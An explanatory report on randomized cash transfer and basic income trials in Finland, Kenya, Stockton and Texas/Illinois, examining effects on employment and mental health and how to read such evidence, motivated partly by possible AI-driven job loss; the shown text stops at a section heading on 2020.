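# What cash transfer experiments show about wellbeing when income no longer depends on work

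## What do cash transfer experiments test, and how should their results be read?

In a cash transfer experiment, people chosen at random receive regular payments, and researchers compare them over time with similar people who receive little or nothing. Governments in the United States and Canada ran the first large experiments in the 1960s and 1970s. A new wave began in 2017, when Finland started paying 2,000 unemployed people and the charity GiveDirectly began a long study in Kenyan villages. Many American cities followed. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, lists at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which gave $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Part of the interest in these experiments comes from the possibility that artificial intelligence will take over much of today's paid work. If it does,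 governments may have to support many adults whose income no longer comes from a job, and it would help to know how such people fare.

Much of the evidence comes from four trials, in Finland, Kenya, the Californian city of Stockton, and parts of Texas and Illinois. All four paid unconditional cash transfers, which is money with no requirement to work, seek work or spend it in a given way. A universal basic income is one kind of unconditional transfer, paid regularly to everyone in a country or community, whatever their income. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income in Kenya* adds that the sum should be enough to meet basic needs. A guaranteed income is another kind, paid regularly to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes.

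By these definitions, only the Kenyan trial tested a universal basic income, since it paid all the adults in a village. The Stockton trial and the Texas and Illinois trial tested guaranteed incomes. The Finnish government called its payment a basic income, but only unemployed people got it. Press coverage often ignores the distinction. For example, DiFeliciantonio (2024), writing in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, called the Texas and Illinois trial a study of universal basic income, although it paid only people on low incomes.

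### Three ways to separate income from work

"Income detached from work" can mean three different changes in a person's life.

A government can remove the conditions from money that people already get, as Finland did. Kela, the country's social insurance institution, ran the trial and reports in *Basic income experiment* (2020) that it paid each recipient €560 a month and deducted the same amount from certain other benefits. Recipients who stayed unemployed therefore had roughly the same income as before, while those who found a job kept the €560 on top of their wage.

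A government or charity can instead add money to whatever people earn, as the trials in Kenya, Stockton, and Texas and Illinois all did. Recipients kept their jobs or farms, or their chance of finding work.

No trial has tested what happens to people's wellbeing when their jobs disappear and a payment replaces their wages. It is hard to see how one could, since it would be unethical for researchers to dismiss people at random. Yet this is the case that a government planning for AI job loss has to consider.

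The differences between the trials matter as much for interpreting the results on wellbeing as for those on work. If Finns who stayed unemployed felt better on the new payment, extra money can explain little of the improvement. Fewer demands from the benefit office or more certainty about next month's income are likelier causes. Recipients in Texas might be happier because of the money, the certainty or a shorter working week, and it is hard to separate these causes using the trial's results.

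### One worker's week

Economists divide a payment's effect on labor supply into an income effect and a substitution effect. Labor supply means whether people have a paid job and how many hours they work.

Dana works 40 hours a week at $15 an hour, so she earns $600, ignoring tax. She then starts to receive an unconditional $230 a week, or about $1,000 a month. An extra hour of work still brings in $15, but she is richer, and richer people tend to buy more of most things, including free time. If she cuts back to 38 hours, her pay falls by $30 and she ends the week with $800 instead of $830. This two-hour cut is the income effect, the change in work that comes from having more money while the reward for an extra hour stays the same. Economists call the same response, measured in dollars, the marginal propensity to earn. Dana earns about 13 cents less for each dollar of unearned income ($30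 divided by $230).

Suppose she instead receives a benefit that starts at $530 for a person with no earnings and shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned. At 40 hours she earns $600, which reduces her benefit to $230, so she again has $830. But an hour off now costs her only $7.50, because the benefit replaces half of the lost pay. If she therefore cuts her hours to 32, she has $480 in pay and $290 in benefit. The income effect alone would have reduced her hours to 38. The further six-hour reduction is the substitution effect, the change in work that comes from a change in the reward for an extra hour.

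The payment in Texas and Illinois did not shrink as people earned more. Eva Vivalt, the University of Toronto economist who helped lead the study, therefore described any fall in work there as "purely an income effect" in *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* (Baggott, 2024).

The reward for work also bears on whether to take a job at all, and here the useful figure is the participation tax rate, the share of gross pay lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits when a person takes a job. Put Dana out of work, on an unemployment benefit of $230 a week that stops when she starts a job. She gets an offer at $600 a week, on which she would pay $70 in tax. Taking it moves her from $230 to $530. Half of the $600 has gone, $70 of it to tax and $230 to the lost benefit, so her participation tax rate is 50 percent. If she may keep the $230 after starting work, as in Finland, only the tax remains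 and the rate falls to about 12 percent. (Real households also draw housing aid and other benefits, which makes the sum messier and the fall smaller.)

Theory therefore predicts opposite effects on work for the two kinds of trial. Finland's payment left jobless people about as well off as before but increased what they gained by taking a job, which should lead some of them to work. An added payment makes people richer without changing what they gain by working, which should let some of them work a little less. Cash can also pay for a car repair or childcare that makes a job possible, an effect the textbook account leaves out. Averaging the Finnish and American results can't show whether "basic income" reduces work, because the trials tested different changes.

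Income and substitution effects describe how people choose when work is on offer, so they don't describe what happens if Dana's employer replaces her with software. Her earnings would fall from $600 a week to nothing, and a payment of $230 would leave her $370 a week worse off. Even if the government paid her the full $600, her hours would still have gone from 40 to zero without her choosing it.

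### The four trials and who paid for them

| Place | Years | Recipients | Sum | Duration | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2017–2018 | Unemployed people aged 25 to 58 on basic unemployment benefits | €560 a month | 2 years | 2,000 paid; about 173,000 in the control group |
| Rural Kenya | Since 2017 | All adults in the chosen villages | $22.50 a month, or $500 once | 12 years, 2 years or a single payment | About 5,000 in 44 villages (12 years); about 8,800 in 80 villages (2 years); 71 villages (single payment); about 11,000 in 100 control villages |
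| Stockton, California | 2019–2021 | Adults in neighborhoods at or below the city's median income | $500 a month | 2 years | About 125 paid; about 200 in the control group |
| Texas and Illinois | 2020–2023 | Adults aged 21 to 40 with household incomes up to three times the federal poverty line | $1,000 a month (control group: $50) | 3 years | 1,000 paid; 2,000 in the control group |

The dollar amounts in the column are misleading if compared directly. In Kenya, GiveDirectly puts the extreme poverty line at $33 a month, so $22.50 for each adult is a lot of money. In Texas and Illinois, the payment was about 40 percent of the average participant's household income before the trial (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*).

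Finland's government ran its trial, with a budget of €20 million, to see whether a simpler benefit would suit a changing labor market. GiveDirectly leads the Kenyan study, which is mainly about poverty. GiveDirectly's *Sending monthly payments to people living in extreme poverty in Africa* describes the study as a $30 million project. Private donors paid for Stockton's trial. An early donor was the Economic Security Project, a basic income advocacy group that Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped start.

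The Texas and Illinois study has the closest tie to AI. In January 2016 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and later chief executive of OpenAI, offered to fund research on giving people enough to live on. Altman (2016), in *Basic Income*, was "fairly confident" that some national version would come as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created great wealth, and wanted early answers to questions such as "Are people happy and fulfilled?" Altman also gave ending poverty and equal opportunity as motives. Other technology founders were interested too, but Ludden (2024), in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, describes a retreat from the early vision of paying everyone toward smaller sums for people on low incomes. Similarly, Altman had proposed giving participants enough to live on for five years, but they received $1,000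 a month for three.

Accounts of who gave what differ. Baggott reports that OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in transfers. TechSpot attributes $14 million to Altman personally and $10 million to OpenAI. These also total $24 million, so Baggott probably combined them. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent* also lists $15 million from the Twitter founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab. Federal research grants helped pay for the design and analysis.

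Altman also sits on the board of OpenResearch, the nonprofit that ran the study. A company whose products may replace workers has a stake in whether cash is a good remedy. Two of the six researchers who wrote up the employment results work at OpenResearch, and the other four work at universities. The main protection against bias is that Vivalt and colleagues publicly registered their planned analyses and list later changes to the plan in an appendix, which makes it much harder to choose analyses that give a flattering result.

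### Reading a trial

People who apply for help, or who get it, differ from people who don't, and those differences can be mistaken for effects of the money. Random assignment addresses this problem. When a lottery decides who gets the payment, the treatment group (those who get it) and the control group (those who get nothing or a token sum) should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. Kela published the computer code that drew its sample. In Kenya the lottery picked whole villages, which allows researchers to see what happens when all the neighbors get paid too. But people in one village share weather, roads and markets, so a sample drawn from 295 villages provides less information than the same number of people picked individually.

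The effect of the payments is the difference in outcomes between recipients and the control group. A change over time within one group is weak evidence, because it may have other causes. Payments in Texas and Illinois, for example, began in November 2020, during the pandemic. A recipient who found a job the next year may have done so because the economy reopened, but the reopening helped the control group too, so comparing the groups removes its influence. The measured effect also depends on what the control group received. In Finland, controls stayed on ordinary unemployment benefit with its usual duties. In the Texas and Illinois trial, controls got $50 a month, so the trial measures the effect of an extra $950 a month.

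Researchers often report effects on feelings in standard deviations, because different surveys use different scales. A standard deviation is the typical spread of scores in a group. If scores on a distress questionnaire typically vary by 5 points and recipients score 1 point lower than controls, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the control group to a position better than about 58 percent of it, which most people would call a modest change.

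Every such estimate comes with a margin of error, usually given as a 95 percent confidence interval. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval includes zero, researchers call the result "not statistically significant". A small trial can produce this result even when the money had an effect, though readers often take it to mean that the money did nothing. A simple calculation from the group sizes in the table, assuming that everyone answers, gives a margin of about 0.22 standard deviations either way for Stockton and about 0.08 for Texas and Illinois. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations would probably be statistically significant in the Texas and Illinois trial but could easily miss significance in Stockton.

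Measuring many outcomes can produce false positives. A researcher who tests 40 outcomes at the usual threshold should expect about two "significant" effects even if the money changed nothing. In good trials, researchers therefore name their main outcomes in advance, combine related questions into a single index, and apply a stricter threshold when they run many tests. In *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, a review for the Jain Family Institute, Landry (2024) looked for studies with a plan made in advance, random assignment, a large sample and similar dropout rates across groups. Of the more than one hundred American pilots, only four studies of sustained payments to a broad group of people met these criteria, including the Texas and Illinois study but not Stockton's.

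Dropout, or attrition, biases the results when it differs between the groups. Suppose that unhappy people in the control group stop answering surveys, while unhappy recipients keep answering out of gratitude. The control group will then look happier than it is, and the payment will look less useful. Vivalt and colleagues kept this problem small. About a year and a half into the payments, 97 percent of participants answered the main survey, and 96 percent answered a year later, with gaps between the groups of 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points. They also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far uneven dropout could have moved the result. If 3 percent more recipients than controls answer, the researchers recompute the effect twice, once without the happiest 3 percent or so of recipients and once without the unhappiest, to get the lower and upper bounds.

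Participants know which group they are in, and no statistical method can fully correct for that. A drug trial can give the control group a placebo, but people can tell $50 from $1,000. Recipients may give more positive answers because they are grateful or want the program to continue, and the control group may give more negative ones because they are disappointed at losing the draw. The Texas and Illinois team softened the disappointment by inviting people to a program that paid "$50 or more" a month. Hiding the payment would defeat the purpose, since much of the benefit may come from knowing that money will arrive next month.

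This matters most for subjective wellbeing, meaning how people rate their lives and describe their feelings, because the usual measures are all questionnaires. On the Kessler scale, people report how often in the past month they felt, for example, nervous, hopeless or worthless. The five-question Mental Health Inventory covers how much of the past month they felt nervous, low, calm or happy. Higher scores on it mean better mental health, whereas on most distress scales they mean more distress. The CES-D, a depression scale, covers how often people had symptoms such as poor sleep or sadness in the past week. The Perceived Stress Scale covers how often life has felt unpredictable or out of control. To measure life satisfaction, researchers commonly ask people to rate their lives as a whole from 0 to 10, or to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

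Researchers can check what people say about their work against administrative records, and the two do not always agree. In Texas and Illinois, employers report wages to the state every quarter. Those records miss many independent contractors, and Vivalt and colleagues could match only a little over 70 percent of the participants who had agreed to share them. Surveys capture casual work, but people may forget things, leave them out, or answer in ways that make them look good. When the team compared the two sources, the effects had the same direction but different sizes, and the team suggested that recipients might be understating how much they had cut back on work. Distress and life satisfaction have no equivalent records. The closest are prescriptions and hospital visits, which can rise simply because people can afford to see a doctor.

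## What happened in Finland when unemployment benefit lost its conditions?

The people in Finland's trial had spent an average of 286 days of 2016 on unemployment benefit and 24 days in work. Of the participants in the four trials, they most resemble the people a government would have to support if work became scarce.

The government announced the experiment in May 2015 and originally wanted to include people with jobs, but the tax authority said it could not make the necessary changes in time, and ministers did not want to wait. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021), the main study of the employment results, describes how the government narrowed the plan to unemployed people. Parliament passed the law on 13 December 2016, Kela drew the names two days later, and the first payments went out on 9 January 2017.

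The draw covered all 175,222 people aged 25 to 58 who had received a flat-rate unemployment benefit from Kela in November 2016. Finns get this benefit if they have little recent work history, have used up their time on a better benefit, or never joined one of the funds that pay benefits linked to past earnings. About a third of the people in the draw had only basic schooling, and a quarter had a first language other than Finland's official ones. Kela picked 2,000 at random, and the other 173,222 became the control group. Most pilots can only study people who want to join, but the law made participation in this one compulsory for those selected.

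Under the ordinary rules, a jobseeker has to register with the public employment service and agree on a plan in an interview every three months. The interview is usually a phone call of 10 to 20 minutes. The plan might require job applications, a training course or a health check, and a person who ignores it can lose the benefit. Recipients of the basic income got €560 every month whether or not they did any of this. That was roughly equal to the ordinary benefit after tax, which was €697 a month before tax.

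Jobless recipients therefore had no extra money, except in January 2017, when nearly all of them received both their first basic income payment and their unemployment benefit for December.

The ordinary benefit includes a supplement for children, so parents would have received 16 to 31 percent more from it than from the basic income. The government let parents in the trial claim the difference, but only if they stayed registered as jobseekers and followed the usual rules. This applied to 42 percent of recipients, who therefore still had some duties.

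### How much more a job paid

Under the ordinary rules, a jobless person who took full-time cleaning work at €2,000 a month, a typical wage for that job, would lose all of their unemployment benefit, because it shrinks by 50 cents for every euro earned above €300 a month. They would also pay income tax and receive less housing benefit. Verho and colleagues simulated these losses for almost 129,000 people in the pool and found an average participation tax rate of 65.5 percent. At that rate, the cleaner would lose €1,310 of the €2,000 to taxes and reduced benefits, and would be €690 a month better off than without the job.

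In the trial, the cleaner kept the €560 but still paid tax and lost housing benefit. The average participation tax rate was 42.5 percent, so the cleaner lost €850 of a €2,000 monthly wage and gained €1,150. The 23-point fall in the rate raised the gain from taking the job by €460 a month, or two thirds. This average increase is less than €560 because some families needed a wage of up to €2,500 to gain the full amount. For a part-time job at €1,000 a month, the rate fell by only 12 points.

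Recipients who found work had about €5,900 more in annual disposable income than comparable controls, according to *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, 2026). This comparison is a little less reliable than the rest of the trial because the payment may have affected who found work.

### Employment and the activation model

Verho and colleagues detected no effect on employment in the first year from a two-thirds increase in the financial reward for taking a job. An increase that large should have had a visible effect if money is what keeps unemployed people from taking jobs. Recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group's average of 49 (95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more), and their earnings for the year differed from those of controls by €9. The share of controls with some work rose from 8 to 18 percent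 during 2017, and the share of recipients with some work followed almost the same path.

The confidence interval for the first-year effect on employment runs from a fall of 5 percent to a rise of 11 percent, which is narrow enough to rule out the response that an earlier trial would predict. In the 1990s, Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project offered long-term welfare recipients, mostly single mothers, a temporary subsidy if they took full-time work. Each 1 percent increase in the gain from working raised their employment by about 0.38 percent, a ratio economists call the participation elasticity. If Finns had responded the same way, a 67 percent increase in the gain would have raised employment by about 25 percent (67 × 0.38).

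Verho and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Canada's subsidy was most generous for low-paid full-time jobs, but Finns got the full benefit of the new rules only at wages above about €1,700 a month, more than many of them may have been able to earn. A better reward for work also does little for people who can't get hired. Many of the Finns lacked skills that employers wanted, and 16 percent had a medical condition, recorded by the employment service, that limited their work prospects.

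In the second year, recipients worked 6.6 days more than the control group's average of 77, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 11.9 days. This difference is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because the government changed the rules for unemployed people midway through the trial.

The new rules, known as the activation model, took effect on 1 January 2018. Jobseekers lost 4.65 percent of their benefit for three months if, in the previous three months, they had neither worked for 18 hours nor spent five days in an employment program. For someone on the flat-rate benefit, this was about €32 a month. Basic income recipients could lose 4.65 percent only of any benefit they claimed on top of the €560, so a parent with one child could lose only a few euros. The reform therefore put much more pressure on the control group.

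The reform could have distorted the comparison in either direction. If the threat pushed controls into short jobs, it hid part of the basic income's effect, and the true figure is above 6.6 days. If it pushed them into training courses, which left less time to look for work, the true figure is lower. Verho and colleagues also suggest that the public argument over the reform drew attention to the rewards of work, and that recipients responded more strongly because they had more to gain. But recipients may just have needed a year to find jobs. The employment gap appeared at about the time the reform began, and the data can't separate these explanations.

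The problem remains in later figures. Salokangas and colleagues found that recipients were 2.8 percentage points more likely to have a job at the end of the year, but this figure combines 2017 and 2018. The difference disappeared once the payments stopped. In *Design and Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, Hämäläinen and Verho (2022) split the results by household type and found improvements only among couples with children. This is odd, and may be due to chance, because the reward for work rose less for families with children than for people without them.

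The first-year figure is the better guide, and it is evidence against the predictions that recipients would rush into work once it paid better or give up on work once the employment service could no longer take away their €560.

### Most recipients kept using the employment service

Recipients were free to ignore the employment service, but about two thirds of them made a new employment plan with it in 2017, compared with 70 percent of the control group. They also spent an average of 97 days that year in training, work practice, subsidized jobs and other employment programs, only 11 percent less than the control group. A year into the trial, nearly half of recipients were still applying for unemployment benefits on top of the basic income.

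Verho and colleagues think extra payments explain much of the attendance. Many of those attending were parents claiming the child supplement. People in a program could also get a tax-free €9 a day for expenses, and some got a daily supplement of €4.74, which together added almost 14 percent to the average participant's benefit. Verho and colleagues add that claiming online had become so easy that people kept doing it when they had little need to. The attendance therefore doesn't show that people enjoyed the programs.

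Ignorance of the new rules is a less likely reason, because every recipient got a letter explaining that wages would not reduce the basic income, and almost 40 percent had contacted Kela with questions by the end of March.

So the trial removed fewer conditions in practice than on paper. Any improvement in the mental health of people who kept attending interviews cannot have come from stopping.

### Mental health in the survey

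The best-known wellbeing result comes from a telephone survey conducted in the last weeks of the trial, from October to December 2018. Interviewers asked the five questions of the Mental Health Inventory, and researchers classed people who scored 52 or lower out of 100 as having poor mental health, meaning they were at risk of a mood or anxiety disorder. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer (2025), in *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health*, reanalyzed the answers of 546 recipients and 981 controls. Sixteen percent of recipients had poor mental health, against 24 percent of controls. The gap was still 8 percentage points after adjustment for background differences, with an interval from 3 to 12.

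That would be a large improvement for a policy that gave most people no extra monthly income. But only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of controls answered the survey, so the difference may partly reflect who responded.

A gap of this size could arise even if the basic income had no effect. Suppose that 20 percent of people in each group had poor mental health, and that a quarter of those people answered the survey in each group. Suppose also that among people in good mental health, 33 percent of recipients answered but only 19 percent of controls did, perhaps because recipients were glad to talk about the trial and controls saw no reason to. The survey would then produce almost exactly the published response rates and gap.

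Nobody knows whether this happened. Rough Lee bounds based on the published figures range from recipients doing 24 points better than controls to a point or two worse. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer used weights that correct for differences in age, sex, region and a few other characteristics. But nobody had surveyed participants before the trial, so the weights can't correct for earlier differences in mental health. The two groups of respondents seem to have differed in other ways too. For example, 34 percent of the recipients who answered had children at home, compared with 28 percent of the controls.

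The activation model may have affected this result as well. By the time of the survey, the control group had spent most of a year under the threat of benefit cuts. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer acknowledge that the reform may have harmed the control group's mental health, in which case part of the 8-point gap reflects that harm.

The two researchers mainly tested whether some groups gained more than others. The gap was 20 points among people aged 30 to 34 and 3 points among those over 55, but a difference that large could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Two other methods, including a machine learning technique that searches for groups with unusual results, also found no clear differences. The survey showed no sign that the basic income harmed any group, though it was too small to rule out moderate differences between groups.

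*Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty‐related outcomes in high‐income countries*, a systematic review, combined the Finnish survey's results on mental distress with Stockton's and estimated a reduction of 0.25 standard deviations. Combining them makes the estimate more precise but can't remove a bias already in the Finnish answers.

### Mental health in the registers

Finland's health registers avoid the response problem because they cover everyone, including people who don't answer phone surveys. Salokangas and colleagues used them to compare almost all the recipients and controls before, during and after the trial.

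| Difference between recipients and controls, in percentage points | 2015–2016 (before) | 2017–2018 (during) | 2019–2020 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought prescribed psychotropic drugs (20 percent at baseline) | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Had a psychiatric visit in primary care (6.6 percent at baseline) | −0.4 | −1.5 | −0.1 |

Psychotropic drugs are medicines that act on the mind, such as antidepressants and sleeping pills. Visits and drug purchases both fell during the trial, which fits the survey, but the evidence is much stronger for visits. The drop in visits was 1.5 points, almost a quarter of the baseline, and the estimate is clearly different from zero. The drop in drug purchases is only borderline statistically significant, and recipients were already slightly less likely to buy these drugs before the trial started.

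The same difference between the two measures appears after the payments ended. The gap in visits vanished. Salokangas and colleagues describe the effect on drugs as no longer statistically significant, which is true, but the estimate barely moved. The registers therefore show clear fading for visits and leave the question open for drugs. (Why gains fade in some trials is a question for a later section.)

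In *Health effects of cash transfers*, Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho (2025) examined all prescription medicines and found that the experiment reduced psychotropic drug use by 8 to 11 percent. They also found signs of fewer outpatient visits to mental health specialists, and no effect on other health outcomes. Later papers describe these results inconsistently. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer give the reduction as 5 to 12 percent and say it was larger among women and among people who had taken such drugs before. Salokangas and colleagues say it was largest among people with no earlier use, and in their own analysis only men bought fewer drugs. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers can count either the people who buy a drug or the doses they buy. Until someone reconciles these accounts, claims about which Finns benefited most are unreliable.

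People may have received less treatment because they couldn't afford to see doctors or had lost touch with services, rather than because they were healthier. Salokangas and colleagues think this unlikely, because Finland has universal healthcare with generous refunds for these drugs, and purchases of other kinds of medicine did not fall.

Some of the fall in psychiatric visits may also have come from recipients needing fewer doctor's certificates. In Finland a person on sickness benefit is exempt from the duties of a jobseeker, and recipients' sickness benefits fell by nearly half in 2017, from an average of €216 a year to €116. Verho and colleagues suggest that some recipients put off applying for disability benefits, which require a year on sickness benefit first. If so, they also had less need of a certificate. A reduced need for certificates would not so easily explain a fall in drug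 purchases.

Together, the registers make it more likely that the survey picked up a real improvement, but they don't confirm its size. The survey's 8-point fall in poor mental health can't be compared directly with the registers' fall of about 1.5 points in drug purchases or visits, because many people with poor mental health never get treatment.

### What could have caused the improvement?

Recipients had less bureaucracy and less to fear from sanctions. They also stood to gain more from a job, and those who found one had more money. In *Finland gave two groups identical payments*, Santens, who campaigns for basic income, credits the removal of conditions, arguing that the money can't explain the difference because both groups got the same amount. But the two groups had the same money only while they were out of work. Hämäläinen and colleagues found that recipients' income was on average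 9 to 11 percent higher, partly because of the double payment in January 2017 and partly because people who found jobs kept the €560. They attribute the health effects mainly to this income, reasoning that most recipients kept claiming unemployment benefits and so still had the duties that came with them.

Extra income could explain the register results, but it does not easily explain the survey results. At the end of 2018, about a quarter of recipients had a job. If their extra income caused the whole 8-point gap, the share of them with poor mental health would have had to fall by about 32 points, but only 24 percent of controls had poor mental health. Even if half of all recipients had benefited from a job at some point, the share among them would still have had to fall by 16 points. Either the survey results overstate the improvement, or something else helped people who stayed jobless.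 The fall in drug purchases recorded in the registers would require a drop of only about 6 points among the quarter with jobs.

Sanctions did not affect the €560, which also weakens the argument that recipients who kept claiming had gained no freedom from conditions. If they missed a compulsory course, they could lose only the top-up, while people in the control group could lose their whole benefit for a time. Knowing this might help someone sleep better even if they attended every interview as before.

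If relief from duties were the main cause of the improvement, parents should have improved less, because they kept more of the duties than other recipients did. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer found no clear difference in the effect between people with and without children at home. This is only weak evidence against the bureaucracy explanation, because the sample was small and parents' €560 was also secure.

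The trial is therefore much better evidence about the combined effect of the changes than about the effect of any one of them, for which it is poor evidence. To separate the effects, the government would have needed at least two more groups. One would have been freed from the duties while its benefit still shrank with earnings. The other would still have had the duties but kept the €560 after finding work. The American experiments of the 1970s varied their terms between groups, but Finland tried only one version.

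## What happened in Kenyan villages promised a basic income for up to twelve years?

The Kenyan trial paid every adult in the chosen villages. Households there received almost no government support, so the payment added to their income, whereas Finland's replaced a benefit of about the same size. The villages are in Siaya and Bomet, two of Kenya's poorer counties. When researchers first visited in 2017, 85 percent of households had gone hungry at least once in the past year. Most families farmed, and about a fifth had some other business.

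The trial covers 295 villages with 14,474 households, according to *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic in Kenya*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023), the main paper on the results, gives the number of households as 15,189. A lottery assigned 44 villages to monthly payments for twelve years, 80 to the same payments for two years, 71 to a lump sum and 100 to no payment. The monthly payment is $22.50 per adult, which the researchers judged enough for the most basic needs. The lump sum is $500 per adult, equal in value to the two-year payments after adjusting for its earlier arrival. Payments go to individuals rather than households, so a woman who leaves her husband keeps hers.

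These are large sums for a village. Over the first two years, the money paid into an average village came to 11 or 12 percent of what households in a control village spent. (The paper's introduction says 15 percent.)

Payments began in the first half of 2018, and the main follow-up survey started in fall 2019. By then, each of the three groups had received about 90% of the two-year sum. The twelve-year and two-year groups had received the same monthly payments and differed only in how long they expected the payments to continue. No other large trial has isolated the effect of promising future payments.

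### Less wage work and more shops

| Difference from control villages | Twelve years | Two years | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per household | +2% | +4% | +3% |
| Household income, without the transfer | +20% | +27% | +51%* |
| Number of enterprises, including farms | +14%* | +5% | +20%* |
| Enterprise revenue | +41%* | +15% | +72%* |
| Revenue minus costs | +52%* | +27% | +65%* |
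| Farm wages | +19%* | +17%* | +9% |
| Construction wages | +40%* | +22%* | +31%* |

An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

People did not work less. Households in the control villages worked 2,752 hours a year, and those in the twelve-year villages worked 62 hours more. The confidence interval runs from about 71 hours fewer to 195 more, so a fall of more than 3 percent is unlikely.

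Households in the twelve-year villages changed the kind of work they did. They spent 100 fewer hours a year working for wages, a drop of about a tenth, all of it in labor on other people's farms. They spent 96 more hours a year on their own businesses outside farming. Most of the new businesses were in retail, and the variety of goods sold nearby seems to have grown.

Some people can work less and benefit from it even when the average amount of work doesn't change. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives* (2025) reports on a separate Kenyan cash transfer trial in which women worked 51 percent less in the three months before and after a birth, and children were better nourished.

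Wages in the villages could have risen because recipients became choosier about work or because employers wanted more workers. To find out which, the researchers asked people the lowest wage they would accept on a public works project. In the twelve-year villages, this figure was about 3 percent higher than in the control villages, but village elders reported that farm wages were 19 percent higher. Greater demand for workers therefore probably explains most of the increase. The amount of wage work on offer did not fall, and Banerjee and colleagues think people from outside the villages took the jobs that recipients gave up.

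The income results are weaker than some summaries imply. Income in the twelve-year villages was 20 percent higher, but the margin of error includes zero. GiveDirectly's *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* (2023), in a section on monthly payments, quotes the paper as finding "positive and significant" effects on household income, but the full sentence in the paper refers only to the two-year and lump-sum villages. Some of the growth in the lump-sum villages came from new arrivals, since the number of households there rose by 13 percent.

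The surveys also did not account for all of the money. The average household had been due about $3,000, adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. Households in the twelve-year villages reported spending about $370 more a year, and recipients across the three groups had built up $580 to $1,150 more in possessions and savings, not counting land. Even the highest of these figures leaves more than a third of the $3,000 unexplained. Land values rose by more than people had received, but mainly because owners put a higher price on land they already had. One of two outside evaluations of the paper, summarized in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*, raised concerns about bias in self-reported answers.

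Two of the five researchers, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and serve as unpaid directors. But the team registered its main outcomes in advance, staff from another organization did the interviews, and 97 percent of households answered.

### Why a promise changed what people did

Twelve-year recipients started more businesses than two-year recipients, though both had received the same amount of money. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of "lumpy" investments, such as a shop, which earn nothing until a person has paid a large sum up front.

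In the researchers' main example, a household has $1,432 in wealth and an income of $341 a month, including the transfer. It could start a business that costs $2,900 and earns a good return, but it can't borrow, and its savings lose value over time because it has no safe place to keep them. A household that gets a lump sum of $3,000 can start the business at once. A household with the twelve-year payment has to save first, which means eating less well for a while, but this is worthwhile because it will have years of further payments to put into the business. A household with the two-year payment would also have to save first, but by the time it had enough, the payments would be about to stop and it would have little left to invest. It does better to spend the money on food, schooling and things for the house.

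In the model, a promise changes behavior only when the investment is expensive compared with the monthly payment. If the business costs $1,450 instead of $2,900, all three households start it immediately. If it costs $2,900 but the payments are twice as large, all three start it, though the two on monthly payments take a little longer.

Other possible explanations are that a guaranteed minimum made people less afraid to risk money on a shop, and that shopkeepers expected more customers because their neighbors would have cash for another ten years. Borrowing against future payments does not seem to have contributed, because household debt did not rise in the twelve-year villages.

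The researchers' best evidence for the saving explanation comes from savings clubs, in which members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. Households in the twelve-year villages paid in $192 more a year than those in control villages, an increase of 70 percent. The increase was $22 in the two-year villages and $44 in the lump-sum villages. The gap between the twelve-year and two-year villages may partly reflect the timing of the survey, which was conducted by phone in fall 2022 and asked about the previous three years. For most of that time, two-year recipients were no longer receiving payments.

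The evidence that the promise itself mattered is also weaker than the evidence that a lump sum beats small payments. The gap in the number of enterprises between lump-sum and two-year villages would arise by chance in about 1 in 100 trials, compared with about 12 in 100 for the gap between twelve-year and two-year villages. Banerjee and colleagues say the trial was too small to compare the three kinds of payment precisely, and they consider these comparisons suggestive.

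### Depression fell least where incomes rose most

All three kinds of payment improved mental health. In the control villages, 47 percent of people scored 16 or higher on the CES-D depression scale, the usual cutoff for risk of clinical depression. The share was 8 percentage points lower in the twelve-year villages, 7 points lower in the two-year villages and 4 points lower in the lump-sum villages. Recipients in all three groups also placed themselves about 0.2 steps higher on the life satisfaction ladder than people in the control villages, who averaged 4.4 out of 10.

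The average CES-D depression score was close to 20 before the trial, and by 2019 it had fallen to 16.4 in villages that received nothing. This fall was larger than the effect of any of the payments, which lowered scores by 1 to 2 points. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed the entire improvement in the paid villages to the cash.

Lump-sum recipients had the largest rise in income but the smallest reduction in depression. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that these households had invested their money in a business and had nothing to fall back on if it failed. A simpler possible explanation is how recently each group had been paid. Nine in ten monthly recipients had received money within the past 40 days, whereas lump-sum recipients had received nothing for well over a year. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

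Comparing the two monthly payments is more informative about security. Two-year recipients knew their money would soon end, while twelve-year recipients had another decade of payments ahead. Yet their depression scores differed by only a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. While the money was still arriving, a longer guarantee made little measurable difference to how people felt, though it may have changed how they invested.

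### When earnings collapsed in 2020

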